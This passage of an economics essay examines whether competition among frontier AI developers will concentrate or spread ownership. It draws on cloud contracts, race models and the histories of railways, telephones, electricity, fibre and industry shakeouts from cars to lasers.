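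Spending to stay ahead includes larger training runs, most research compute, high salaries for leading researchers, and free or underpriced services that attract users. This spending is endogenous, meaning that how much is enough depends on what rivals spend rather than on a technical requirement, because a developer needs a better model than its rivals have.

The cost of chips and data centres is only partly sunk, since their owner can sell them or rent them out, as xAI did with Colossus 1. Renting compute normally avoids a sunk cost, but a long contract can create one. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, and owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. It pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity, so the obligation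 builds up over time.

### Where the formula breaks down

A start-up can rent compute by the hour to train a small model, so for many developers F is much lower than the cost of a data centre. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists rented capacity, open-weight models, smaller models and cheaper inference among the things that lower barriers to entry. Renting by the hour helps little at the frontier, where developers need so much capacity that they reserve it years ahead.

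The formula also assumes that firms leave when they can't cover their costs, but in AI, investors may cover the losses. If the sums in the example are yearly amounts and 15 firms compete in the $100 billion market that can support only 10, each firm earns about $440 million and spends $1 billion. Investors could keep all 15 in business by covering their combined losses of about $8.3 billion a year, and might do so for several years if they expected some of the firms to fail and the rest to become very profitable. Google and Meta can also pay for AI from their advertising revenue. AI may therefore have more developers today than the market can support in the long run.

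Products also differ. Goldstein and Salib argue that some people prefer Claude's manner, while others use Claude for programming and ChatGPT for mathematics, and may pay for both. When customers have such preferences, an extra competitor reduces margins less. If every firm in the $100 billion market could keep a 20% margin however many rivals it had, the market would support 20 firms instead of 10.

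But if customers saw the models as interchangeable, price competition could be harsher than the formula assumes, and the market would support fewer than 10 firms. Korinek and Vipra thought price competition in 2024 was close to this extreme. Such competition gives firms a strong reason to spend on making their models better, or at least different.

### A prize for the leader

In Sutton's model, firms raise their spending to win customers. Frontier developers may also be racing to build a far more capable AI. If the first to succeed would take most of the profit, coming second would be worth little.

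Suppose two companies have equal chances of winning a prize worth $1 trillion. If spending another $10 billion raises one company's chance by two percentage points, its expected winnings rise by $20 billion. Its rival can make the same calculation. If both spend the money, their chances are equal again and each is $10 billion poorer.

A prize of this kind concentrates investment if the odds of winning it rise more than proportionally with spending, though nobody knows how steeply they rise. Suppose one company spends $50 billion and another spends $5 billion. If their chances were proportional to their spending, the smaller company would have a 9% chance, and a dollar would have the same expected return in either company. If their chances were proportional to the square of their spending, the smaller company would have only a 1% chance, and a dollar invested in the larger one would have ten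 times the expected return.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that each decide how much of their compute to use for making AI more capable. They start with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but faster research raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three. The laboratories take 18 months when they race, and would take 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff.

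Racing at that speed is worthwhile for a laboratory only if it gains enough from arriving a month earlier to outweigh an 8.3-percentage-point increase in the cumulative risk measure. The laboratory wants profits sooner and bears only part of the risk that its research creates, which together account for 0.75 of those points. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for the prize.

That result depends heavily on how Gan set up the model. Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the laboratories devote half their compute to research, rather than measuring it. Anything the other two forces can't explain therefore counts as the effect of the contest. Gan also leaves current customers out of the laboratories' payoff, so the model cannot separate a race for a future prize from the competition for sales that Sutton described. The model is more useful for showing how a contest affects behaviour.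 Adding laboratories gives each one a stronger incentive to race, so new entrants would not necessarily make the leaders spend less.

Korinek and Vipra suggest that the leader might take most of the market because a developer with better models can use them to speed up its own research and build the next models sooner. This could widen its lead with every generation. Anthropic appears to take this possibility seriously. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) identifies "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, as Anthropic's core business plan. Mowshowitz writes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

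OpenAI's lead shrank quickly after 2023, so the record up to late 2024 does not support the idea that a leader's advantage keeps growing. But AI did much less of the research then. Even if investors think a winner-takes-most outcome is unlikely, a small chance of a large enough prize can justify a very large investment in a company that might win.

### Ties between cloud companies and developers

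Developers need compute long before they have the revenue to pay for it, and the big cloud companies have both compute and money. By late 2024, Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI and become its exclusive cloud supplier. Google and Amazon had invested in Anthropic. When OpenAI raised money in October 2024, it insisted that its investors not fund its rivals.

Large companies also absorbed some of the start-ups that fell behind. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models was an important reason for these deals.

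*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) attributes the concentration of capital to a circular arrangement between cloud companies and AI developers. A cloud company invests in a developer, which spends the money on that company's cloud. The cloud company records the spending as revenue, while the developer's larger training runs help justify a higher valuation in its next funding round. On this view, high training costs were never technically unavoidable, but they made the arrangement work and discouraged competitors who had no such partner.

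Anthropic's accounts suggest that this circular flow of money explains only part of its growth. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. So customers had paid for most of Anthropic's computing. Investors' money may have mattered more in the company's early years, when it had few customers, and may matter again as its commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft fall due.

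Cloud contracts like these can favour established developers. A cloud company can build a data centre more confidently when a customer has promised to pay for it regardless of use. A newcomer without much revenue can't credibly promise tens of billions of dollars, so it has to compete for whatever capacity is left.

*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) describes a market forming into coalitions of Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with its own laboratory. Anthropic's contracts cut across these groups, since it has commitments to all three suppliers, the largest of them to Google. Spreading its purchases gives Anthropic some protection if one supplier treats it badly. But all three are hyperscalers, so choosing among them does little to spread ownership of compute.

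Cloud partnerships have also helped more companies reach the frontier, though they have made those companies more dependent on a few owners of compute. Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and in 2017 it had more money and computing capacity than any start-up. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it partly with money from other technology companies. Korinek and Vipra add that close ties can lower prices by removing one layer of profit, and can give a supplier the confidence to build specialised equipment.

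### Easy switching and fast copying

Customers and techniques move easily between developers, which should weaken the leaders. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Price cuts are consistent with easy switching. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for its o3 model and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025.

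Switching is not always easy. Korinek and Vipra note that habit keeps many users from switching. Kshirsagar and Chen argue that models are becoming interchangeable, but that a business may find it hard to leave an AI application once it is built deeply into the business's operations. That would protect the application's supplier, which may not be the model's developer.

New techniques spread quickly even though the leading laboratories stopped publishing much of their research after 2022. In late 2024, OpenAI introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By the end of 2025, Anthropic and Google were using the same approach in their best models. Goldstein and Salib estimate that developers of open-weight models are about six months behind the frontier, and conclude that no leader can charge monopoly prices for long.

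The economists Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj explain how a market can be concentrated even when firms copy each other quickly. They distinguish a firm's control over its discoveries from its control over the other assets a competitor would need, such as specialised infrastructure, and they expect tight control over those assets to concentrate the market. A rival can copy a training method in months, but building a large data centre takes longer and costs billions, and the developers with the most compute can apply a copied method on the largest scale.

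Fast copying can even increase the amount of capital a leader needs. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on a model and can charge a premium only until others match it. To recover the $5 billion, the developer must earn $2.5 billion a year above running costs if matching the model takes two years. If it takes six months, the developer must earn at a rate of $10 billion a year and then pay for the next model.

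## Who owned the railways, power grids and telephone networks after their investment booms?

Railways, electricity and telecommunications each drew enormous investment in a short time, and in each case the spending later fell. Their history is some of the best evidence on whether a slower AI race would spread ownership. Ownership usually became more concentrated after a boom, while use of the technology kept growing.

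| Industry | At the turning point | About ten years later | About thirty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Just over 40 companies in 1843 | Fewer, larger companies, competing on main routes | Close to a monopoly, according to a parliamentary report of 1872 |
| US railroads | 350 companies in 1872 | A larger network, after another boom in 1881 | Seven groups with two-thirds of the mileage in 1906 |
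| US telephones | One company until 1893–94 | Bell with about half of all telephones in 1907 | Bell dominant again by the 1920s |
| US electricity | Eight holding companies with nearly three-quarters of the private industry in 1932 | Regional monopolies | Regional monopolies |
| US telecoms | Many new carriers in 2000 | A handful of large carriers | Too early to know |

### British railways after the 1840s

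In 1843, British railway companies averaged 36 miles of track each. Parliament had to approve every new line, and the backers of an estimated 1,263 new railways were trying to meet its November 1845 deadline. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) cites estimates that construction peaked at 6.7% of GDP in 1847 and totalled about 17% of a year's GDP from 1846 to 1848. That fits the 15% to 20% that Odlyzko, a mathematician who studies financial manias, gives for the capital invested in the British railway manias of the 1840s and 1860s.

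The boom in railway shares ended when investors saw how many new lines would be built. Prices began to fall in the autumn of 1845, before most of them existed, and by April 1850 shares had fallen 66% from their peak. Dividends dropped from 7.0% of the shares' face value in 1847 to 2.7% at the end of 1850.

Companies kept building because each feared what its rivals would build if it stopped. In 1843 the London and South Western had the only railway between London and Southampton, an 80-mile journey. By 1850 a passenger could take the Great Western most of the way and the London and South Western for the last 32 miles. This route was eight miles longer, but a modest discount could make up for the extra distance.

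This defensive building both enlarged companies and increased competition. The established companies averaged 153 miles of track by 1850, partly because they had merged. One merged company, the London and North Western, had more paid-up capital than the Bank of England. But the share of established companies' routes with no alternative from another company fell from 85% to 66%. Passenger numbers grew by 180% during the 1840s but passenger receipts by only 109%, so the average passenger paid about a quarter less.

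Campbell and Turner conclude that railway managers had responded sensibly to a bad situation. In 1850, companies with larger networks earned better returns, although full profit figures exist for only 17 companies. The companies might all have done better if none had expanded, but one that held back alone would have lost traffic.

Construction then slowed, but mergers continued. The network quadrupled in length during the 1840s and grew by only about half in the 1850s, according to UMass Dartmouth's *Construction of the rail network in Britain, 1830-1900* (2018). In February 1872, the minister Chichester Fortescue told Parliament that amalgamation had added 5,000 miles to the larger railways in twenty years, even though a parliamentary committee had opposed it (Hansard). Those 5,000 miles were more than a third of the whole network.

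Historians and contemporaries disagree about how much competition survived. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Railway.com* (2016) lists competing lines on many main routes in 1852 and still more in 1867, and concludes that companies had little success in suppressing competition. Fortescue's committee concluded nearly the opposite in 1872. According to The Spectator's summary, *The Railway Amalgamation Report*, the committee found that the companies had ended every form of competition except carriage by sea. One explanation for the disagreement is that companies with lines between the same cities can still agree on fares, and companies did set up price cartels and profit-sharing agreements in the 1850s and 1860s.

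Parliament could stop railway mergers. The Spectator reported that in 1873 a joint committee rejected one between the London and North Western and the Lancashire and Yorkshire. Britain still had 123 railway companies in 1914, though a few large ones did most of the business. The government reduced them to four under an Act of 1921 and nationalised those four in 1948.

Most of the gains went to the railways' users. Passenger journeys rose from 25 million in 1842 to 322 million in 1870. *How Good Was The Profitability Of British Railways, 1870-1912* (Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts, 2009) cites an estimate that railways returned 15% to 20% a year to society between 1830 and 1870, counting owners' earnings and users' savings. The fifteen major companies earned only about 5.1% on their capital in 1872 and 4.3% in 1893. The gap is large, though the comparison is loose because the periods differ.

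Many more people also owned shares in the railways than ran them, so control of the tracks was far more concentrated than the wealth invested in them. In 1900, the Great Western's largest shareholder held only 1.5% of the company (Crafts, Leunig and Mulatu, 2007, *Were British Railway Companies Well Managed in the Early Twentieth Century*). Control of a hyperscaler can likewise be far more concentrated than its ownership when its shares are in millions of pension accounts.

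### American railroads after 1873

The American railroad network doubled to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872. Spending peaked at $400 million a year in the early 1870s, or nearly 5% of GDP, according to Ahamed's *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026). Railroads raised more than three-quarters of their money by selling bonds, and a company that can't pay interest on its bonds can go bankrupt even if its trains are full. By the autumn of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 companies were paying dividends.

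The banker Jay Cooke had promised to raise $100 million for a second line to the Pacific. By early 1873 he had raised $14 million, and he was lending the railroad his depositors' money, which they could withdraw at any time. His bank failed that September. Within two years, a third of American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest, and construction of new lines had almost ceased.

This bust set the network back by about five years, and then building resumed, with further booms in 1881 and 1893. Much of the consolidation under a few owners came only after the 1893 boom. In 1893 alone, courts appointed receivers to run insolvent companies with more than 27,000 miles of railroad, according to Daggett (1908). That December, 24% of national mileage was in receivership, according to the business weekly Bradstreet's. Bankers such as J.P. Morgan then reorganised the bankrupt lines and joined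 them into larger systems.

By 1906, seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the 228,000 miles of railroad in operation and 85% of railroad earnings, according to a history published by the University of Groningen. If the seven had equal shares of those earnings, they would contribute about 1,030 points to the HHI, a little below the 1,230 points that the five hyperscalers contribute to the index for AI compute. Unequal shares would raise the railroad figure.

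A national index understates the railroads' power, though, because each group dominated its own region. A farmer in the north-west depended on James J. Hill's lines and gained little from Morgan's lines in the south-east. AI compute is less local, since a customer can often use a data centre hundreds of miles away.

Congress tried to restrain the railroads with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, but the act did little at first. The Theodore Roosevelt Center describes three stronger measures from Roosevelt's presidency: a court ruling that let the government dismantle a railroad trust, a 1903 law against secret discounts, and the Hepburn Act of 1906, which let regulators set maximum rates. The trust was Northern Securities, which Hill and Morgan had set up to combine competing lines. The Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1904, but Hill still dominated the north-west two years later.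 Capping rates probably helped shippers more than breaking up the company did.

### Telephones after Bell's patents expired

New competitors can break up a concentrated market without an investment bust, as they did in the American telephone industry. Alexander Graham Bell's two main patents expired in 1893 and 1894. Until then, only the Bell companies had the legal right to supply telephones in the United States, and the country had fewer than 300,000 telephones. Thousands of independent companies and farmers' cooperatives then entered the market, many in small towns that the Bell companies had neglected. By 1907, Americans had about six million telephones, and the independents operated nearly half.

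Starting a telephone company was cheap because a small exchange could be useful on its own. People in a farming town mostly wanted to call one another, so a local company did not have to match Bell's national network. Where Bell and a local company served the same city, one company's customers usually couldn't call the other's, so many businesses paid for two telephones.

Bell, by then part of American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), cut its prices, bought independents and generally refused to connect the others to its long-distance lines. Under the threat of an antitrust case, AT&T promised in 1913 to allow such connections and to limit its purchases of competitors. Congress loosened the restrictions on mergers in 1921 because it had come to consider duplicate networks wasteful. By the mid-1930s, Bell again had about four-fifths of the country's telephones, and it remained dominant until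 the government broke up AT&T in 1984.

So the telephone industry was less concentrated for only about a generation. The change began because a legal barrier disappeared, and Bell's control of long-distance lines helped to reverse it. In AI, a new developer may likewise be able to copy a model's design but still need compute that its larger rivals own.

### Electricity and the 1935 holding company act

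Early American power companies typically served one town or part of a city. By the 1920s, holding companies, which own controlling shares in other companies, had bought hundreds of them. Samuel Insull of Chicago built one of the largest holding-company groups.

Holding companies let one person control large companies with little money. Suppose a power company has $100 million of capital, half from bonds and half from voting shares. Just over $25 million buys a majority of the votes. If a holding company raises that sum with the same mix of bonds and shares, about $6.25 million is enough to control it. Adding a second holding company on top reduces this to about $1.6 million. But bondholders at each level are paid before shareholders, so a modest fall in the power company's earnings could wipe out the investment of the owners at the top.

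Insull's electricity empire collapsed in 1932, during the Depression, destroying over $2 billion of investors' money, or nearly $50 billion today, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. At the time, the eight largest holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the investor-owned electricity industry.

Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935. It generally limited each holding company to a single connected system and banned ownership structures with the most layers of holding companies. The number of registered holding companies fell from more than 200 in 1938 to about 20 two decades later, as they sold power companies or dissolved. Ownership of power companies became less concentrated across the country because the law required it. Ordinary households still had to buy power from one regional monopoly, but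 state regulators set the price.

Cheap power changed manufacturing. A steam-driven factory ran its machines by belts from one large engine, so they had to stand close to the drive shafts. Electric motors freed factories from this layout and made assembly lines possible, according to work by the economic historian Paul David that Kshirsagar draws on. The power companies sold more electricity but did not receive a share of the factories' savings.

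### Fibre after 2000

Investment in information technology, which includes far more than fibre-optic cable, rose from 3% of American GDP in 1995 to nearly 5% in 2000. New carriers borrowed heavily to lay tens of millions of miles of fibre, much more than the internet then needed. When their revenues fell short of expectations, many of the new local carriers failed, and WorldCom filed for what was then the largest corporate bankruptcy in American history.

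Some of the buyers were newcomers who paid a small fraction of what the networks had cost. A Singaporean company paid $250 million for control of Global Crossing, which had failed with about $12 billion of debt. India's Tata group paid $130 million for an undersea network that had cost Tyco more than $2 billion. Google bought unused American fibre in the mid-2000s and built a private network with it.

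Most of this spread of ownership didn't last. Verizon took over WorldCom's successor, MCI, and Level 3 bought several weaker rivals and, in 2011, Global Crossing. CenturyLink, now called Lumen, bought Level 3 in 2017. In 2024, Lumen signed about $8.5 billion of contracts with customers including Microsoft to connect data centres for AI.

The fibre remained useful because carriers could raise its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. Streaming and video-calling companies later used it without having paid for the excess construction. AI chips lose their value much faster than fibre.

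### Perez's theory of booms and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez gave the best-known general account of such cycles in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She identifies five revolutions since the 1770s, each lasting about half a century, including steam and railways, electricity and steel, and computing. In the first half, which she calls installation, investors chase quick profits and overbuild the new infrastructure. After a crash, governments reform finance and other institutions. In the second half, which she calls deployment, businesses put the infrastructure to wide and productive use.

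On this view, a slowdown in AI spending could begin the technology's most useful period. But Perez's claim is mainly about how a technology spreads through the economy, and a technology can be widely used while its ownership remains concentrated, as happened with the railways.

It is hard to decide which crash counts as the turning point. Perez places the turning points of these revolutions around 1850, in the mid-1890s and after 2000, which leaves out 1873, the largest American railroad crash of its time. When no obvious golden age followed the dot-com crash, she argued that it and the 2008 financial crisis were two parts of the same turning point. That may be right, but a theory whose turning point can be moved is hard to test on five cases. Rosenberg and Frischtak (1984) had already objected that nobody had shown why long technological waves should recur or keep to a regular timetable.

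A crash isn't necessary either. The Economist's *What if the AI bubble bursts* cites a study of 51 innovations between 1825 and 2000, of which 37 came with bubbles and 14 did not. British railways don't divide neatly into Perez's installation and deployment phases, because people were already travelling on them in growing numbers before the crash. Passenger journeys grew by about 14% a year between 1842 and 1850, during the mania and the crash, and by less than 8% a year over the next two decades. The later growth still added many more journeys in total, so Perez is right that most of the use came after the boom.

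The Economist also notes that busts often displace the leading firms. The largest electric-lighting companies of the late nineteenth century all changed hands when they ran short of cash. This pattern makes today's leaders less secure, but a new owner can be just as dominant.

### Who captured the gains?

Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues that AI may break the pattern in which investors lose money and society gains. Ownership consolidated after the American railroad, electricity and telecoms busts, but he thinks three limits kept the owners from taking most of the benefit. They charged by the ton, the kilowatt-hour or the month instead of taking a share of their customers' success. They could see little of what customers did with the service. And they found it hard to enter their customers' businesses, which required different skills, as farming does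 from running a railroad. Regulation eventually strengthened these limits, particularly by capping rates and requiring railroads to serve all customers on similar terms.

He argues that AI companies have none of the three. They charge by the token with no legal cap, so the developer of a successful application pays more as it grows. They can tell from the pattern of requests which applications are succeeding. Microsoft and Google also sell software that competes with their customers' products. If this lets them collect enough revenue to justify their spending, the bubble might never burst, but the gains would stay with a few companies.

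The point about pricing is the weakest. Suppose two businesses each buy $1,000 of answers from a model, and one earns $1,500 from them while the other earns $100,000. Charging by use doesn't capture the second firm's profit, just as two factories pay the same for a kilowatt-hour whatever they earn from it. To capture it, the supplier would need to raise its price for everyone or charge the more profitable customer more, and competitors or regulators can prevent either.

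The historical limits were also less firm than Kshirsagar's summary suggests. Railroads charged customers differently by giving large shippers secret discounts, which led Congress to ban the practice in 1903. Several Pennsylvania railroads owned coal mines and carried their own coal in competition with other producers. The Hepburn Act largely barred railroads from carrying goods they had produced. Kshirsagar acknowledges that railroads tried to expand in this way and that effective regulation came nearly twenty years after the 1887 act.

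The benefits of railroads had been spreading for decades by then. Overbuilding probably explains part of this. Once a company has laid track, carrying another ton costs little, so a company with large debts and a nearby competitor will accept a low price for extra traffic. British fares fell in the 1840s with very little rate regulation. AI prices have fallen for similar reasons, as several developers with expensive models compete for customers. The danger Kshirsagar describes is therefore greatest after a slowdown, when some of those competitors have failed or merged and nobody is building excess capacity. American railroads and power companies reached that stage, and governments then capped their prices.

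Kshirsagar's other two points are stronger. A railroad could guess at a farm's success from its shipments, but a company that runs a model may be able to see the customer's actual work, unless a contract or technical protection prevents it. Software companies can also enter a neighbouring market much more easily than a railroad could take up farming. Kshirsagar contrasts AI with ordinary cloud computing, in which Amazon supplied Netflix with servers but Netflix wrote the software that made its service valuable. With AI, the supplier's model may do much of the valuable work.

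Kshirsagar himself suggests that open-weight models could instead spread the gains. A business that downloads a model can run it on its own machines or rent them from any cloud company. The model's developer can't raise the price later or watch how the business uses it. The weights also don't wear out, so if a developer fails, others can keep using and improving its published models, as later companies used the fibre of bankrupt carriers. Kshirsagar recommends supporting this alternative with public access to compute and rules that make it easier to switch between services.

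British railways suggest that even an imperfect substitute can provide some competition. Campbell and Turner calculated how much farther passengers would have had to travel by the next-best route if a stretch of line had closed. For the lines that existed in 1843, the typical detour fell from 22% to 9% by 1850, which was short enough to put pressure on fares. For journeys of less than ten miles, the detour was still more than ten times the original distance, so the railway kept an effective monopoly.

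An open-weight model that is slightly worse than the best one is like the 9% detour. It limits what a developer can charge for tasks it does well enough, such as summarising documents or answering routine questions, but not for work that only the best model can do. Customers who choose the open model still need chips to run it, and many will rent them from a hyperscaler.

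## Do new industries end up with more producers or fewer?

The number of producers in a new industry usually rises for some years and then falls, often by more than half, while sales keep growing. Economists call the fall a shakeout. Shakeouts have happened in railways and telephones, whose customers depend on large networks, and also in products as simple as electric blankets.

### Counting producers

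The economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper described this pattern in 1982 after studying 46 products. They divided an industry's life into five stages. At first only a few firms sell the product. Then many firms enter, the number of firms levels off, more firms leave than enter, and finally the number stabilizes.

*The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms* (Agarwal and Gort, 1996) used a directory of American manufacturers to follow 25 products from their introduction until 1991. The averages below divide the entry and shakeout stages into two parts each. A figure of 1.00 means that the number of producers equaled the product's average over its whole history.

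| Stage | Average length (years) | Relative number of producers |
|---|---|---|
| Few sellers | 9.8 | 0.20 |
| Rapid entry | 13.7 | 0.95 |
| Slowing entry | 5.8 | 1.39 |
| Plateau | 6.4 | 1.58 |
| Early shakeout | 10.1 | 1.24 |
| Late shakeout | 7.1 | 0.91 |
| Maturity (to 1991) | 15.0 | 1.07 |

The average number of producers fell by 42% between the plateau and the late shakeout. Klepper and Miller (1995), in *Entry, Exit, and Shakeouts in the United-States in New Manufactured Products*, report that falls of 50% or more are common. The number of firms joining each year dropped from 21% of those already in the market during the years of entry to 5% during the shakeout, while the share leaving each year rose from 5% to 11%.

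Shakeouts are common but not universal. Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, found a peak in the number of producers for 26 of 33 products. Half of them had peaked by the age of about 25, but electric shavers took five years and outboard motors took 53. Seven products, including ball-point pens and contact lenses, had not peaked by 1991. An early fall in the number of producers may also be temporary. *Abandoning Innovation in Emerging Industries* proposes that some industries have a "mini shakeout", recover to a higher peak and only then have their main shakeout.

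A market can lose many producers without becoming much more concentrated. Suppose four firms each have 20% of sales and 200 small firms share the rest equally. The HHI is 1,602. If 160 of the small firms close and the other 40 split their sales equally, the index rises only to 1,610. To judge a shakeout, we also need to know how the leaders' share changed.

### Cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin

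*Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (Klepper and Simons, 1997) covers four American industries that had severe shakeouts. The producer counts for three of them come from *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries* (Klepper) and *Submarket Dynamics and Innovation* (Buenstorf and Klepper), a history of the tyre industry.

| Product | Most producers | Later number |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 272 (1909) | 9 |
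| Tyres | 278 (1922) | 49 (1950) |
| Televisions | 105 (1949) | 21 |

Penicillin had far fewer producers, roughly 30 at its peak in the early 1950s. Its shakeout began about seven years after the drug went on sale.

The leaders' share also rose in cars and tyres. Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had more than 80% of the car market by 1930. The combined share of the four largest tyre makers rose throughout the 1920s and reached 79% in 1931.

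The number of tyre makers fell from 278 to 122 between 1922 and 1929 while output grew strongly, so weak demand did not start the shakeout. Another 73 makers disappeared during and after the Depression, which means about two-thirds of the fall came in years of growth. *The Industry Life-Cycle of The Size Distribution of Firms* (Dinlersoz and MacDonald, 2005) uses output to distinguish a shakeout from an industry's decline. The number of firms falls in both, but output rises during a shakeout and falls during a decline.

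In both tyres and television, about one in ten early entrants became industry leaders, compared with about one in a hundred later ones. Klepper counted 105 firms that began making tyres between 1901 and 1911, and 11 of them became leaders. Of the 406 that entered between 1912 and 1925, only five did. In television, seven of the 72 firms that entered from 1946 to 1948 became leaders, compared with one of the 84 that entered over the next nine years.

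### Why early entrants pull ahead

In Klepper's explanation, a new product sells at a high price, so even small firms can make money and many enter. Each firm needs time to find customers and build capacity, so early entrants are usually larger than later ones.

Large firms then have more reason to do research. Suppose a $500,000 project would cut the cost of making a tyre from $10 to $9.80. A firm that makes 10 million tyres a year would save $2 million, but a firm that makes 100,000 would save $20,000, so only the large firm would do the research.

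The large firm expands because its cost is lower, and this pushes down the price. At $9.90 a tyre, it earns $1 million a year before paying for the research, while the small firm loses 10 cents on every tyre. A newcomer would also start small and lose money. So new firms stop entering, the small firms begin to leave, and the survivors take over their sales.

Copying does not prevent this. In Klepper's model, every firm can use last year's discoveries for free, so a year later the small firm can also make a tyre for $9.80. By then the large firm may have cut its cost to $9.60. The advantage comes from the newest improvements, and only a large firm can afford to keep producing them.

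Experience also matters, because some firms enter a new industry with better research skills. When television began, the United States had 265 radio manufacturers. The larger and more experienced ones were more likely to start making televisions, and they lasted longer.

The record of inventions fits this account. The leading firms made 22.5 of the 24 major television innovations on Klepper's list for 1946 to 1979, counting one shared innovation as half. In tyres, firms outside the leading group contributed a quarter of one innovation out of 16. But the leading firms may have become leaders because they were inventive, so these figures can't separate the effect of size from that of talent.

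Klepper had also expected firms to shift from improving the product to cutting the cost of making it. Car and tyre makers roughly followed this pattern, but in televisions and penicillin, product innovation increased after the shakeout began. Klepper and Simons concluded that larger firms did have an advantage, but in research on both products and production methods.

Leaders can still lose their position to people who used to work for them. Early semiconductor leaders included established electronics firms such as General Electric and RCA, but many of their successors were spin-offs, companies founded by former employees of other firms in the industry. Two of Fairchild's founders left to start Intel in 1968. Klepper found that spin-offs from leading firms did especially well. In Detroit, about 17% of car spin-offs started with more than $300,000, compared with 5% of the city's other new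 car companies.

Klepper thinks spin-offs often begin when a firm rejects an employee's good idea. Once an industry has only a few producers and nobody can enter, employees can no longer start firms to pursue such ideas. He suggests that this contributed to the later decline of the American car, tyre and television industries. Zenith, the last large American television maker, came under the control of South Korea's LG in 1995.

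### Inventions and old equipment

Other economists think a single invention can cause a shakeout. *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* (Jovanovic and MacDonald, 1994) attributes the shakeout among tyre makers to the Banbury mixer, a machine patented in 1916 for blending rubber with chemicals. In the paper's model, an invention makes large-scale production cheaper. Firms that master it expand, the price falls, and firms that fail to master it leave. No firm has to leave if the invention makes little difference to costs.

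The mixer is a weak candidate. Its manufacturer sold it in several sizes to any tyre maker that wanted one, and it improved only one of five production stages, which each cost about the same. Buenstorf and Klepper point instead to a new product, the cord tyre, which lasted longer because its threads didn't rub against each other. In 1917 only ten firms made cord tyres, which accounted for 10% of sales. Their share reached 48% by 1922, and by 1925 nearly all tyres were cord tyres.

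The cord tyre at first drew firms into the industry, and 249 entered between 1917 and 1922. Nobody knew how quickly it would spread, so some newcomers bet on it while many established firms hesitated. But it also opened a new area of research in which large firms had an advantage, and more than half of the newcomers had left the industry within five years. A new kind of product can therefore increase the number of producers for a while and make the eventual shakeout worse.

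*Entry and Exit Echoes* (Jovanovic and Tse, 2009) attributes shakeouts to aging equipment. When an industry begins, many firms buy equipment at about the same time. As newer equipment improves, the price of the product falls, until the old machines earn less than they cost to maintain. Their owners must then replace them or leave the industry. Because many firms reach this point at about the same time, a shakeout follows, and it comes sooner where technology improves faster.

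| Product | Average annual fall in price | Years from first sale to shakeout |
|---|---|---|
| Penicillin | 57% | 7 |
| Fluorescent lamps | 21% | 2 |
| DDT | 20% | 12 |
| Styrene | 6% | 31 |
| Television | 5% | 33 |
| Electric shavers | 5% | 8 |
| Zippers | 4% | 63 |
| Phonograph records | 3% | 36 |

The general tendency is clear, but the sample is only eight products, and televisions and shavers had very different timing despite the same rate of price decline. The dates are also uncertain. Television's 33 years shrink to eight if the count starts when rapid entry began, instead of at the first sale, and ends at the middle of the shakeout.

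Airlines provide more direct evidence. Jovanovic and Tse (2006), in *Creative Destruction in Industries*, found that the planes of American airlines about to close averaged 17 years old, compared with 10.4 years at surviving airlines. That fits their theory, but an airline in financial trouble might also put off buying new planes, in which case its old planes would be a result of its trouble rather than the cause.

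Shakeouts can also have less technical causes. Many firms may enter at once, discover that they are not good at the business and leave a few years later. Wang (2006), in *Learning, Diffusion and Industry Life Cycle*, argues that the number of producers begins to fall when an industry runs out of new customers, so a slowdown in demand growth would cause a shakeout. In Klepper's model, a shakeout happens even if demand never changes.

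### How lasers avoided a shakeout for 35 years

The American laser industry gained producers from 1961 until 1996. *Latent submarket dynamics and industry evolution* (Bhaskarabhatla and Klepper, 2014) attributes this to the variety of lasers. Carbon dioxide lasers cut thick metal, helium-neon lasers read barcodes, and excimer lasers treated the human eye. Each type produced light of a different wavelength, so one could rarely replace another.

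Most laser companies made only one or two types of laser. A large maker of metal-cutting lasers had no particular advantage in making lasers for barcode scanners, and each separate market, or submarket, was too small to justify heavy research. New types of laser kept creating openings for new firms. *Submarkets and the Evolution of Market Structure* (Klepper and Thompson, 2003) models an industry of this kind, in which firms grow by entering new submarkets and leave the industry when the submarkets they serve disappear.

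A technical advance then joined the submarkets. Solid-state lasers, which use a crystal, had needed bulky lamps to supply them with energy. Around 1988, small semiconductor lasers became good enough to replace the lamps. This made solid-state lasers cheaper, and efficient enough to use with devices that change the wavelength of their light, so one technology could now compete in many submarkets. Research on it could therefore earn returns across a much larger market.

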